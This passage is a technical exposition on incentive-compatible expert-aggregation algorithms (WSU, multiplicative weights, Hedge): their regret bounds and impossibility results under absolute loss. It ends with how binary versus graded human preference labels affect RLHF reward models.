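Multiplicative weights is a weighted-score update (WSU) with a step size that grows with the average loss in the current round. Because that loss depends on the outcome, the stakes are higher under one outcome than the other, which gives experts a reason to misreport. WSU instead fixes the step size before anyone reports.

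In the earlier example with three experts, expert 1 believes 0.5, the other two report 0, and the step size is 0.5. If expert 1 is honest, the average loss is 0.75 if the event happens and 0.083 if it doesn't. Multiplicative weights therefore has an effective step size of 0.80 in the first case and 0.52 in the second, which is why expert 1 did best to report 0.533. Under WSU, the step size is 0.5 in both cases, and expert 1's expected share works out at

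1/3 + p(1 − p)/9

This is highest at p = 0.5.

| Expert 1's report | Share if the event happens | Share if it does not | Expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4044 | 0.3156 | 0.3600 |
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.4167 | 0.3056 | 0.3611 |
| 0.533 | 0.4202 | 0.3018 | 0.3610 |

With only one rival reporting 0, where multiplicative weights made 0.486 the best report, WSU again makes it 0.5.

### The regret proof

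The proof that WSU is no-regret resembles the one for multiplicative weights but is shorter. It relies on the fact that no share can exceed 1.

Let i be the best expert in hindsight, and let Lₜ be that expert's loss in round t minus the average loss ℓ̄ in the same round. The sum of Lₜ over all rounds is the best expert's total loss minus the learner's expected total loss, which is −R. Expert i starts with a share of 1/K, and each round multiplies it by 1 − ηLₜ. The final share is at most 1, so

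(1/K) · (1 − ηL₁)(1 − ηL₂) ⋯ (1 − ηL_T) ≤ 1

Taking logarithms gives

Σₜ ln(1 − ηLₜ) ≤ ln K

The next step replaces the logarithm with something simpler. For every x up to ½,

ln(1 − x) ≥ −x − x²

To check this, consider the function ln(1 − x) + x + x². Its value at x = 0 is zero and its derivative is x(1 − 2x)/(1 − x), which is negative for x below 0 and positive between 0 and ½. The function therefore has its minimum at zero and is never negative in this range. Since η is at most ½ and Lₜ lies between −1 and 1, the inequality applies with x = ηLₜ, and

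−η Σₜ Lₜ − η² Σₜ Lₜ² ≤ ln K

The first sum is −R. Dividing by η and rearranging gives

R ≤ (ln K)/η + η Σₜ Lₜ²

Each Lₜ² is at most 1, so the regret is at most (ln K)/η + ηT. Choosing η = √(ln K / T) makes the two terms equal, and

R ≤ 2√(T ln K)

This step size is at most ½ when T is at least 4 ln K. For three experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 210, compared with 148 for Hedge. The bound matches that of multiplicative weights, so truthfulness does not worsen the worst-case guarantee in this setting. Because experts have no reason to misreport under WSU, its bound also applies to belief regret, unlike the bounds for the other two algorithms.

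The proof assumes that the learner follows one expert chosen at random. If the loss is convex, as the quadratic loss is, the learner can instead predict the weighted average of the reports. The same bound holds because the loss of the weighted average is never more than the weighted average of the losses.

The learner also has to know T in advance to set η. If T is unknown, the learner can run WSU in blocks, each twice as long as the last, and reset all shares to 1/K at the start of each block. Freeman and colleagues show that this raises the regret bound to about 6.8√(T ln K). Because of the resets, a report in the last round of a block doesn't affect the expert's next share, so honesty is still a best choice in that round but no longer the only one.

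### Earlier forms of the same update

Mathematicians had already studied this update without thinking about incentives. Gaillard, Stoltz and van Erven (2014), in *A Second-order Bound with Excess Losses*, analysed ML-Prod, an algorithm that gives each expert a separate step size. Mortazavi and colleagues noticed that ML-Prod is identical to WSU when all the step sizes are equal. The bound R ≤ (ln K)/η + η Σₜ Lₜ² is therefore a special case of the main theorem in the 2014 paper.

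That bound can be much better than 2√(T ln K), because it depends on how much the best expert's loss differs from the learner's. If the two never differ by more than 0.1, the sum of Lₜ² is at most T/100. A learner who knew this could choose a step size ten times larger and cut the bound to a tenth.

Gaillard and colleagues showed how to get nearly the same benefit without such knowledge by adjusting each expert's step size to that expert's record. They also proved that the regret then stays bounded when the losses are independent draws from one fixed distribution. But the incentive guarantee does not carry over. With separate step sizes, the learner follows expert i with probability proportional to the expert's weight times step size, so it has to divide by a total that changes with the outcome, which is what made multiplicative weights manipulable.

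Freeman and colleagues observe that WSU also fits a gambling model from *Coin Betting and Parameter-Free Online Learning* (Orabona and Pál, 2016). In each round, a gambler bets a fraction β of their wealth on a coin whose outcome g can be any number between −1 and 1, which multiplies their wealth by 1 + βg. In WSU, the wealth is the expert's share, the fraction is η, and the outcome is the average loss minus the expert's own.

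Orabona and Pál proved that a betting strategy that makes wealth grow quickly on favourable coins gives a learner with low regret. The proof for WSU is an example, because an expert who beat the learner by too much would own more than the whole pot. Orabona and Pál's strategy bets a larger fraction on experts with a good record, so it needs no step size. However, the resulting shares are not linear in an expert's latest loss, so the argument for truthfulness no longer applies.

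### Football forecasts

Freeman and colleagues tested WSU on forecasts from a public competition that FiveThirtyEight ran on National Football League games. Before each game, the site published information about the two teams, and participants gave a probability that one of them would win. A public leaderboard, updated after every game, showed the most accurate forecasters.

The data covered the 2018–19 and 2019–20 seasons, with 267 games in each. More than 15,000 people took part each season, but only 302 in the first and 375 in the second forecast every game. For each value of K, the researchers drew 10 groups of K forecasters from those with complete records and ran every algorithm 50 times on each group. They used the quadratic loss and measured regret against the best forecaster in the group. They tested two versions of each algorithm, one that followed one randomly chosen forecaster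 and one that averaged the forecasts.

WSU and multiplicative weights performed almost identically in both versions, for every group size and throughout the season. Hedge did better than either. Results were similar in the second season.

The match with multiplicative weights is expected from the formulas, since the two updates differ only in the factor 1/(1 − ηℓ̄), which is close to 1 when η is small. The result is still useful because the theoretical bound is too loose to tell us much about a single season. For five forecasters and 267 games, the bound is about 41, or 0.155 per game, while someone who reported 0.5 every time would lose only 0.25 per game. Freeman and colleagues found that the averaging version of WSU did considerably better than the bound guarantees.

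The experiment gave all the algorithms the same recorded forecasts, which people had made under FiveThirtyEight's rules with its leaderboard in mind, so it does not test whether people report more honestly under WSU. If forecasters had known that multiplicative weights was setting their influence, some might have reported differently and made its predictions worse. The comparison leaves out this possible advantage of WSU. It shows only that WSU predicts almost as well as multiplicative weights when the reports are the same.

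Freeman and colleagues also ran a longer simulation with 50 experts and 2,500 rounds, in which the best group of experts changed halfway through. WSU again matched multiplicative weights. The averaging versions of all the algorithms had negative regret, because the average of the experts' beliefs was close to the best possible forecast and beat every individual. Hedge did worst among these versions, so its advantage on the football data is not universal.

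### Can a truthful algorithm match Hedge?

Hedge reaches regret of order ln K under the quadratic loss by taking advantage of the loss's shape. When η is at most ½, exp(−η(p − y)²) is a concave function of the report p, a property called exp-concavity. A learner who averages the reports therefore has a loss ℓ(p̄, y) that satisfies

exp(−η · ℓ(p̄, y)) ≥ Σᵢ πᵢ exp(−ηℓᵢ)

The right-hand side is the factor by which the total raw weight shrinks in that round. Comparing the total with the best expert's raw weight, as in the proof for multiplicative weights, gives a regret of at most (ln K)/η, which is 2 ln K when η = ½. For five forecasters, this bound is 3.2, however long the season lasts.

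This rate depends on a large step size that does not shrink as T grows, but Hedge gives experts the strongest reason to exaggerate when the step size is large. The bound of 2 ln K is guaranteed for the experts' reports but not for their beliefs.

WSU cannot simply use the same step size. Take the two experts who always report 1 and 0, and set η to ½. If the event does not happen in the first ten rounds, expert 1's share falls to about 0.002. Suppose the event then happens in three rounds out of every five. While expert 1's share is this small, each correct forecast multiplies it by about 1.5 and each wrong one roughly halves it. Every five rounds multiply the share by about 0.84, so expert 1 keeps losing share even though it is now the more accurate expert. The learner continues to follow expert 2 and loses about 0.2 more per round than expert 1 does, whether or not it averages the reports.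 Under Hedge, the ratio of expert 1's weight to expert 2's would rise by a factor of 1.65 every five rounds.

A smaller step size makes this trap harder to fall into but slows the learner in finding a good expert. This suggests that WSU with one fixed step size cannot have regret of order ln K, even for the quadratic loss.

Freeman and colleagues left open whether some other truthful algorithm can do so. The uniqueness theorem for wagering mechanisms leaves a designer few options. The algorithm could score the experts with a different proper loss from the one it uses for its own predictions. It could vary the step size from round to round, or use more of the experts' history than their current shares. Or it could give up one of the theorem's other conditions, such as sybilproofness.

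The question still appears to be open. Later work has addressed other problems. *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts* (2023) studies a learner who chooses several experts at once under the quadratic loss, Komiyama and colleagues study forward-looking experts, and *Incentive-compatible Bandits* improves WSU-UX, the version of WSU for a learner who hears from only one expert per round.

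## Losses that do not reward honesty: the lower bounds for absolute loss

Multiplicative weights and WSU rely on a proper loss for their truthfulness, but a learner may care about a loss that is not proper, such as the standard example, the absolute loss |p − y|. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) justifies this loss by considering a learner who predicts 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. This learner is wrong with probability |p − y|, so the total absolute loss is the expected number of mistakes.

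When experts are honest, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' algorithm has regret under absolute loss of at most √(T ln(K + 1)/2) + ½ log₂(K + 1), which is about 84 for three experts and 10,000 rounds. Roughgarden and Schrijvers proved that when experts are strategic, a broad class of algorithms has belief regret that grows in proportion to T. Their experts are myopic and want to maximize their raw weight, the objective that makes honesty easy to achieve under a proper loss.

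### Why experts report 0 or 1

An expert minimises the expected absolute loss by reporting 0 or 1, whichever they think more likely. Under multiplicative weights, that report also maximises their expected raw weight, whatever the step size. Hedge has the same problem, because its expected multiplier is convex in the report and so is largest at 0 or 1.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers give an example with two equally weighted experts who believe 0.49 and 1. Their average belief is 0.745, a fairly clear yes. But the experts report 0 and 1, which average 0.5, so the learner has to break the tie arbitrarily. Beliefs of 0 and 0.51 would lead to the same reports, although they average 0.255, a fairly clear no.

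### Learners that must answer yes or no

The weighted majority algorithm predicts 1 if the weighted average of the reports is above ½ and 0 if it is below, so its loss in each round is 0 or 1. No deterministic algorithm that predicts only 0 or 1 can have vanishing regret, even with honest experts. Suppose one expert always says 0, another always says 1, and the outcome is always the opposite of the learner's prediction. The learner is wrong in all T rounds, while the better expert is wrong in at most T/2.

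We measure the learner by a factor, which is its total loss divided by the best expert's, ignoring terms that grow more slowly than T. With honest experts, weighted majority achieves a factor of 2, which is the best possible. From here on, "the best expert's loss" means the loss of that expert's beliefs.

With strategic experts, the standard version of weighted majority can lose about 4 times as much as the best expert would by reporting its true beliefs. Suppose the same two experts make predictions over 1,000 rounds, but now each is certain when right and almost undecided when wrong. Expert 1 believes 0 when the event does not happen and 0.499 when it does, but always reports 0. Expert 2 believes 1 when the event happens and 0.501 when it does not, but always reports 1. The learner still makes 1,000 mistakes. The better expert makes at most 500 wrong reports, and the belief behind each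 has a loss of only 0.501, so the total loss of its beliefs is at most about 250.

The factor is at most 4. An expert who rounds to the wrong answer held a belief at least ½ away from the outcome, so rounding at most doubles an expert's loss. The learner's loss is at most about twice the expert's loss after rounding.

### A truthful rule with a factor of 3.41

To get honest reports, the learner has to update raw weights with a proper scoring rule, even though it will judge its own predictions by the absolute loss. Roughgarden and Schrijvers use the spherical rule, which divides the probability an expert gave to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²). Writing s for the expert's absolute loss |p − y|, the update is

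w ← w · [1 − η(1 − (1 − s)/√(p² + (1 − p)²))]

An expert with belief b expects a spherical score of

[bp + (1 − b)(1 − p)] / √(p² + (1 − p)²)

This is the length of the vector (b, 1 − b) times the cosine of its angle with (p, 1 − p). The cosine is largest when the two vectors point the same way, which happens only at p = b, so the rule is strictly proper.

The performance guarantee comes from comparing the total weight with the best expert's weight, as in the proof for multiplicative weights. Whenever the learner is wrong, the weighted average of 1 − s is at most ½. The square root is never below 1/√2, so the average spherical score is at most √2/2, and the total weight shrinks by a factor of at least

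1 − η(1 − √2/2) ≈ 1 − 0.293η

The square root is also never above 1, so an expert with absolute loss s keeps at least 1 − ηs of their weight. Comparing the two rates gives a factor of at most 1/0.293, which is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. The same argument for the quadratic loss gives only a factor of 4, because a mistake may shrink the total weight by as little as η/4.

### The scoring-rule gap

A truthful rule can't bring the factor down to 2, because it must give undecided experts a better score than the absolute loss does. If a scoring rule is symmetric between the two outcomes and rescaled so that a certain report scores 1 when correct and 0 when wrong, an expert who believes ½ expects to score ½ by reporting 0 or 1. If the rule is also strictly proper, an honest report of ½ must score more than that. Roughgarden and Schrijvers call the excess the scoring-rule gap, γ. Under the absolute loss, by contrast,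 an expert who always reports ½ loses exactly as much as one who reports 0 or 1 and is right half the time.

| Rule | Score for a report of ½ | Gap γ | Proved lower bound on the factor | Guaranteed upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spherical | 0.707 | 0.207 | 2 + 1/5 | 3.41 |
| Quadratic (Brier) | 0.75 | 0.25 | 2 + 1/4 | 4 |

The lower bounds come from a sequence with three experts, all of whom report honestly. Here it is for the quadratic rule, over 900 rounds:

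1. For the first 800 rounds, expert 1 reports ½, expert 2 reports 0 and expert 3 reports 1. The outcome is always the opposite of the learner's prediction.
2. Expert 1 has no effect on the prediction, so the learner follows whichever of the other two has more weight. That expert turns out wrong and loses weight, and the learner then follows the other one, who is wrong in turn. After 800 rounds the learner has lost 800 and each expert has lost 400.
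3. The weights are no longer equal. Every two rounds multiply expert 1's weight by (1 − η/4)², roughly 1 − η/2, and the others' by 1 − η. With a step size of 0.01, expert 1 ends up with 7.5 times the weight of expert 2.
4. For the last 100 rounds, expert 1 reports 1, expert 2 reports 0 and expert 3 reports ½. The event never happens. The learner follows expert 1 and is wrong every time, while expert 2 loses nothing more.

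The learner has lost 900 and expert 2 has lost 400, a factor of 2.25. A different step size would not help, because it scales the speeds at which expert 1 gains and loses its lead by the same proportion. In general, the proof gives a factor of at least 2 + 1/⌈1/γ⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The learner does worse on this sequence than the proof requires. After 900 rounds, expert 1 still has 2.7 times the weight of expert 2, so the learner keeps following expert 1 for about another 100 rounds. By then the learner has lost 1,000 and expert 2 has lost 400, a ratio of 2.5. For small step sizes, the same calculation gives a ratio of 2 + 2γ for any symmetric rule, which is about 2.41 for the spherical rule.

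Asymmetric rules instead fail when two experts always disagree and take turns being wrong. The experts have the same absolute loss, but their weights diverge. Eventually the one with more mistakes also has more weight, and the learner follows the wrong expert. Together, these cases show that every truthful deterministic algorithm in the class has a factor strictly above 2.

How far the factor exceeds 2 depends on the rule. A smaller gap can't always make a rule better, though Roughgarden and Schrijvers suggest that it does. A truthful rule with a gap near zero has to score a report of 0.48 almost like a report of 0, and 0.51 almost like 1. Suppose two experts with equal weight report 0.48 and 0.51, respectively. The learner predicts 0, the event happens, and only the first expert loses much weight. In the next round, the first expert reports 0 and the second reports 1. The learner follows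 the second, and the event does not happen. The weights are now roughly level again, and the learner has lost 2 while the first expert has lost 0.52. Repeating this, with an occasional extra round to keep the weights level, gives a factor close to 3.85.

### Randomising does not restore vanishing regret

A learner can bring the factor down from 2 to 1 by randomising when experts are honest, but the sequences above prevent this when experts are strategic. Whenever the deterministic learner was wrong, at least half the weighted opinion favoured the wrong answer, so a learner who randomises in proportion to that opinion has an expected loss of at least ½ in that round. Its total expected loss is at least half the deterministic learner's, so if the deterministic learner's factor is above 2, the randomised learner's is above 1. In the 900-round example, the randomised learner's expected loss is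 at least 450, while expert 2's loss is 400. The learner's regret is therefore at least 50, and at least 500 if the sequence is ten times as long.

The best guarantee that Roughgarden and Schrijvers found for a randomised learner is a factor of 2.62. Their learner updates weights with the Brier rule, which simplifies to multiplying each weight by 1 − ηs². This is multiplicative weights with the quadratic loss. The learner predicts 1 with probability equal to the weighted average of the reports, but rounds that average to 0 or 1 when the average is within 0.382 of either.

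The rounding deals with experts who are correct but not quite certain. If they all report 0.9 and the event happens, a learner who predicts 0.9 loses 0.1, but the weights fall by only 0.01η. The proof relies on the total weight falling whenever the learner loses something, and here it barely falls, so the learner rounds 0.9 up to 1 and loses nothing.

The threshold θ = 0.382 balances two cases. If the learner rounds to the wrong answer, it loses 1 and the total weight falls by a fraction of at least η(1 − θ)². If it doesn't round and loses L, the weight falls by a fraction of at least ηL², which is at least ηθL because L is at least θ. These guaranteed decreases per unit of loss are equal when (1 − θ)² = θ, which gives θ ≈ 0.382 and a factor of 1/θ ≈ 2.62 in the loss bound.

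Roughgarden and Schrijvers left open how much of the distance between their upper and lower bounds is real.

### Simulations

The worst-case sequences are contrived, so Roughgarden and Schrijvers also simulated ten experts who switch between a good state and a bad one with probability 0.1 each round. The outcome is a coin toss. In the good state, an expert's belief is usually close to the truth, with an average error of about 0.2. In the bad state, the belief is on the wrong side of ½, with an error anywhere between 0.5 and 1. They assumed that experts report honestly under truthful rules and round their beliefs to 0 or 1 under the standard one. The learner randomises and uses a step size of 0.01.

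After 10,000 rounds, averaged over 30 runs, the truthful algorithms had lost about 1.02 times as much as the best expert, and the standard algorithm had lost between 1.15 and 1.2 times as much. After 200,000 rounds, the ratios were about 1.003 and 1.14. The choice of truthful rule made little difference, and the paper concludes that honest reports may matter more than the exact update.

The experiment is a weak test of how well each update rule finds a good expert, however, because all ten experts are equally good in the long run. A learner who never changed the weights would eventually do just as well. The experiment mainly measures how much rounding increases the error. The average error of the beliefs is 0.474, and rounding raises it to 0.541, which is 1.14 times as much.

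A second set of simulations used the three-expert sequence and a variant of it, with 10,000 rounds and a step size of 0.0001. The factors were close to 2 + γ, for example 2.25 for the Brier rule and 2.21 for the spherical rule. Roughgarden and Schrijvers took this to suggest that their analysis of the sequence is nearly tight. But the length they chose for the last phase fixes the factor at 2 + γ in advance, and a longer phase would have raised it.

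### How far the impossibility reaches

The result covers algorithms that multiply each expert's raw weight by a function of that expert's report and the outcome, and that predict with the same weights. Mortazavi and colleagues call these restrictions mild, but the second one matters. A conference reviewer of Roughgarden and Schrijvers's paper pointed out that an algorithm need not use weights at all, and that one that sometimes published bogus weights could still have no regret.

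A learner could exploit this by keeping two sets of weights. It would publish one set, updated with the quadratic loss, and make its predictions with another, updated with the absolute loss. Experts who want only a high published weight would report honestly, and the learner would have regret of order √(T ln K) against their beliefs. This could work for pollsters who want a good public rating, but experts who want influence would care about the hidden weights and go back to reporting 0 or 1.

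Assuming that experts want a share of the weight doesn't help the learner either, at least under WSU with the quadratic loss. For small step sizes, WSU changes the ratio between two experts' shares at almost the same rate as multiplicative weights does, so the undecided expert gains the same lead.

Giving up on truthfulness is another possibility. In many problems it could not help, because a designer can build a truthful mechanism that works out each person's best lie and submits it for them. That argument fails here because a report affects both the expert's weight and the learner's prediction. Roughgarden and Schrijvers therefore examine the function that gives the best report for each belief:

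- If it gives two beliefs b₁ < b₂ the same report, or reverses their order, the factor is at least 2 + (b₂ − b₁). The learner can't tell the beliefs apart, so an adversary can let the expert hold whichever is closer to the outcome. The standard algorithm and Hedge both fall under this case.
- If it is continuous and strictly increasing, the three-expert sequence or its asymmetric counterpart still works, with beliefs chosen to produce the required reports.

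The proof does not cover strictly increasing functions with jumps, or rules under which a belief has several best reports. Nobody has shown that such a rule would do better.

### Whether to use the absolute loss at all

The same reviewer mainly objected to scoring anyone with a loss that is not proper. Roughgarden and Schrijvers defend the choice by noting that FiveThirtyEight rated pollsters mainly by absolute error. But FiveThirtyEight compared polls with vote shares, which can take any value between 0 and 1, whereas the theorem concerns events that either happen or don't.

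The difference matters because a forecaster minimises expected absolute error by reporting the median of their beliefs, and expected squared error by reporting the mean (Gneiting, 2009, *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*). The median is a sensible estimate of a vote share, but for a yes-or-no event it is 0 or 1 unless the forecaster considers the two outcomes equally likely.

Even for continuous quantities, a score that doesn't match the question can rank a constant forecast above the true mean. Gneiting simulated 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price. A statistician who knew the process and always reported the true mean had an average absolute error of 0.97, slightly worse than the 0.96 of a pessimist who said 0.05 every day. Under squared error, the statistician did much better, with an average of 5.07 against the pessimist's 7.61. Evaluators can avoid this problem by telling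 forecasters the scoring function in advance, or by asking for a specific quantity and using a score that rewards reporting it.

The impossibility does not apply if the designer can judge the learner by the quadratic loss. Multiplicative weights is then truthful and no-regret for experts who want raw weight, and the WSU algorithm of Freeman and colleagues is truthful and no-regret for experts who want a share of the total weight. For forward-looking experts, Frongillo and colleagues obtain no-regret results under the quadratic loss, and Komiyama and colleagues obtain them under any strictly proper loss.

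The three-expert sequence shows why switching to the quadratic loss helps. After the 900 rounds, expert 1 has a quadratic loss of 300 and expert 2 has 400, so a learner judged by the quadratic loss is right to favour expert 1. Under the absolute loss the totals are 500 and 400, so expert 2 is better. But if the learner actually loses money through mistakes, judging it by the quadratic loss does not reduce them, and the learner can still end up following the expert who makes more of them.

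## Binary choices or probabilities: what a report format can reveal

Multiplicative weights and WSU make honest reporting an expert's best strategy only if the expert can report a probability. Hao and Duan assume that raters submit a number between 0 and 1, but most preference data for language models record only which of two responses a rater clicked. Even an honest rater can't report a probability such as 0.7 in that format.

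Some developers collect more detail about preferences than they use in training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes five-point and eight-point preference scales, and notes that developers have still reduced the answers to a binary signal for training. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the team behind Meta's Llama 3 recorded four strengths of preference, merged the top two and discarded the rest. In *The urban right to AI* (2026), people compared images with a slider, but DPO needed binary labels, so the slider positions became wins and losses.

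### Two accounts of a click

Suppose a rater believes that response a is better than a′ with probability b, and the learner treats a click on a as a report of 1 and a click on a′ as a report of 0. Under the quadratic loss, clicking a has an expected loss of 1 − b and clicking a′ has an expected loss of b. A rater who wants raw weight under multiplicative weights, or a share of the weight under WSU, therefore clicks a whenever b is above ½, so beliefs of 0.51 and 0.99 produce the same click. Under the absolute loss, experts choose such extreme reports even when they could report a probability. Here the format allows only 0 or 1, so the learner can't recover b even with a proper loss.

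The Bradley–Terry model, the usual reward-model formula, gives the probability that a rater prefers a as σ(r(a) − r(a′)). It assumes that a rater with a weak preference sometimes clicks the other response, so the frequency of clicks reveals the strength of the preference. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) instead interprets the probability as the proportion of a population that prefers a, with each click coming from a randomly chosen member. Individual raters can then click deterministically without contradicting the model. But if every rater believes with probability 0.6 that a is better, they all click a, so the frequency measures how many people lean towards a, not how strongly.

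*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) adds a parameter for each rater that is 0 if the rater clicks at random and 1 if the rater follows Bradley–Terry exactly. As the parameter goes to infinity, clicking becomes deterministic. Rewarding raters for accuracy can therefore push the parameter above 1, making their choices less random than the reward model assumes.

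Raters with no weight at stake often change their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of chatbot responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response only 68 per cent of the time. Raters who independently picked their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time on each occasion would agree with themselves at that rate, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It is unknown whether raters would be this inconsistent if their choices affected their future influence.

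### What deterministic clicks do to a reward model

If all raters believe with probability 0.6 that a is better, and click as Bradley–Terry assumes, the best-fitting difference d = r(a) − r(a′) is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. If they believe it with probability 0.99, the best fit is 4.60. But if raters always click the option they think is more likely better, every click goes to a in both cases, and the training loss −ln σ(d) keeps falling as d grows, so no finite d is best. The length of training, any penalty on large scores and the need to fit other pairs then limit d, and none of these depends on how sure the raters were.

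Occasional mistakes make the best fit finite but not correct. If raters press the wrong button 2 per cent of the time, the best fit is ln(0.98/0.02), or 3.89, whether their belief is 0.51 or 0.99. For a belief of 0.51, it should be ln(0.51/0.49), or 0.04.

A reward model may be far too confident even when it ranks most pairs correctly. Liu and colleagues trained reward models on labels simulated from a stronger reward model. With no ties among the labels, one of their models had a cross-entropy loss of 6.48 against the simulated probabilities. When a quarter of the training pairs were ties, the loss was 0.60. Accuracy was similar in both cases, at 93.6 and 94.7 per cent, so the higher loss must have come from overconfidence. Overconfidence matters later in training because reinforcement learning maximises the average score, and an exaggerated difference between two similar responses can outweigh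 a real difference elsewhere.

More data of the same kind won't necessarily fix this. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, found that all but one of the 6,765 prompts in the training data from HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, had only one distinct pair of responses. With one recorded preference per pair, a reward model has to infer frequencies from similar pairs. They also point out that even random clicks identify only the difference in reward relative to the noise, so doubling both the difference and the noise leaves every click probability unchanged.

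### A cost that grows with every round

This example is a new calculation, not a published result. A rater's belief is 0.9 in half the rounds and 0.6 in the other half, in an order the learner can't predict. The rater is calibrated, so the event happens 90 per cent of the time when they believe 0.9 and 60 per cent of the time when they believe 0.6. They always click yes. The clicks are the learner's only information, so its best prediction is 0.75 in every round.

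| Learner's prediction | Expected quadratic loss when b = 0.9 | Expected quadratic loss when b = 0.6 | Average | Excess over beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rater's belief | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.165 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.1125 | 0.2625 | 0.1875 | 0.0225 |
| 1, taking the click literally | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.085 |

The gap of 0.0225 is the variance of the beliefs that lead to the same click. Because it recurs in every round, the learner's expected belief regret is 225 after 10,000 rounds and 22,500 after a million, while WSU's regret bound for three experts rises only from about 210 to about 2,100. Ordinary regret does not show this problem because it compares the learner with the clicks, whose loss is 0.25 a round. A learner who predicts 0.75 therefore has a regret of −625 after 10,000 rounds and seems to be outperforming its expert.

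Clicks also make it harder to tell who is accurate. Suppose another rater believes the probability is 0.75 in every round. This rater is also calibrated but knows less, with an average loss of 0.1875 compared with the first rater's 0.165. Both raters always click yes, so no update rule that uses only clicks and outcomes can give the better one more weight.

A slightly finer scale removes most of the added loss from binary reports. If the rater can report 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, the best report under quadratic loss is the value nearest their belief. The rater in the example would report 1 when they believe 0.9 and 0.5 when they believe 0.6, and a learner who knew this could recover both beliefs. Rounding to the nearest of the five values adds at most 0.0156 to the expected loss per round. The total added loss still grows in proportion to T, but much more slowly than with binary reports.

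### Random thresholds

A yes-or-no answer can reveal more about the rater's belief if the learner changes the question. Suppose the learner draws a number c uniformly between 0 and 1, shows it to the rater and asks, "Is the chance that a is better above c?" A rater who answers yes wins a prize if a turns out to be better. A rater who answers no enters a lottery that pays the same prize with probability c. If the rater believes that a is better with probability b, they expect to win with probability b by answering yes and c by answering no, so they do best to say yes exactly when b is above c.

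*Explaining the BDM* credits the idea to Grether in 1981 and its formal study to Karni in 2009. Economists like it mainly because it works whatever the person's attitude to risk. Under an ordinary scoring rule paid in money, someone who dislikes risk may distort their report to make the payment less variable. Here the prize is always the same, so the person only has to prefer a higher chance of winning it to a lower one, as *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* explains.

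The scheme reproduces the quadratic score. Suppose a rater says yes whenever c is below some number p, which need not be their belief. Averaged over c, their chance of winning is

∫₀ᵖ y dc + ∫ₚ¹ c dc = py + (1 − p²)/2 = ½[1 − (p − y)²] + y/2

The rater can't affect the last term, and the rest is half of one minus the quadratic loss.

If raters want weight instead of a prize, the learner can replace the lottery with a loss. The loss is c for a yes when a is not better, 1 − c for a no when a is better, and 0 for a correct answer. A yes then has an expected loss of (1 − b)c and a no has b(1 − c), so yes has the lower expected loss exactly when c is below b. Averaged over c, the loss is p²/2 if y = 0 and (1 − p)²/2 if y = 1, which is half the quadratic loss in both cases. The loss never exceeds 1, so WSU can use it directly and remains truthful for myopic raters. The two raters who always clicked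 yes now have average losses of 0.0825 and 0.09375, and the better one gains weight over time.

The answers also fix the reward model. Because c is uniform, it falls below b with probability b, so a truthful rater says yes with probability b. Counting yes as 1 and no as 0 therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the belief. Bradley–Terry assumes that raters click at random in this way, but here the randomness comes from the learner's choice of c. With enough answers from raters whose belief is 0.6, the fitted difference settles at 0.41 instead of growing without limit. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if labels equal the true preference probability on average, the expected cross-entropy loss is the same as if the learner had trained on the probabilities themselves.

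A single answer is still very noisy, with a variance of b(1 − b). In the example with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.6, the learner can tell which belief the rater holds only if c falls between the two, which happens in 30 per cent of rounds. The gap falls from 0.0225 to 0.01575 per round, so the learner's belief regret still grows in proportion to T. Random thresholds are good for scoring raters and for training on many comparisons, but they don't recover the belief in every round.

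The learner can recover the probability p by asking for it first and drawing c afterwards, as *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025) describes. The learner then works out the rater's yes or no from the stated number. The incentives are identical, but people may find this procedure harder to follow. *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents* compared stating a number with a "clock" version in which the threshold rises gradually. When enough participants were naive, the clock elicited beliefs more accurately, partly because people were more likely to find the best strategy. All these versions need someone to establish which response was better, though Baillon and Xu (2021), in *Simple bets to elicit private signals*, use threshold bets for judgements that nobody can verify.

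### Do graded labels work in practice?

The theory treats a stated probability as a precise statement of belief. Human raters are less precise, but how strongly they say they prefer a response seems to carry some information. In the repeated judgements from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, raters who had called one response "much better" preferred it again in 34 of 46 cases (74 per cent), against 17 of 29 (59 per cent) for "slightly better". With so few cases, the difference could easily be chance. The researchers then tested their models on the strong preferences only.

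Khorasani and colleagues had far more data, from HelpSteer3. They set aside one rater's judgement, kept the pair if the others all preferred the same response, and checked whether the missing rater agreed. Agreement was 96.4 per cent when the others' average strength of preference was 1.5 or less on a three-point scale, and 100 per cent when it was higher. Perfect agreement over nearly 4,000 votes suggests that few strong disagreements remained in the data. The test is also little help in judging calibration, as Khorasani and colleagues acknowledge. It doesn't show that a strength of 2 corresponds to any particular probability, or that the steps between strengths are equal.

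Asking people for numbers may not be the best way to get calibrated answers. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026) cites earlier findings that people show little overconfidence on two-choice questions but a lot when they give numerical confidence intervals. The researchers therefore had 480 people answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each possible digit in an image. Liu and colleagues suggest giving verbal labels a numerical meaning, such as telling raters that "slightly better" means 75 per cent of people would prefer that response. This would make the labels easier to use, but raters would have to predict other people's preferences instead of giving their own.

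Models can learn to state probabilities from binary labels alone. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) trained model raters on 50,000 prompts with one label each and rewarded their stated probabilities using a quadratic or logarithmic score. The labels came from another model, so calibration here means matching that model's preferences, not people's.

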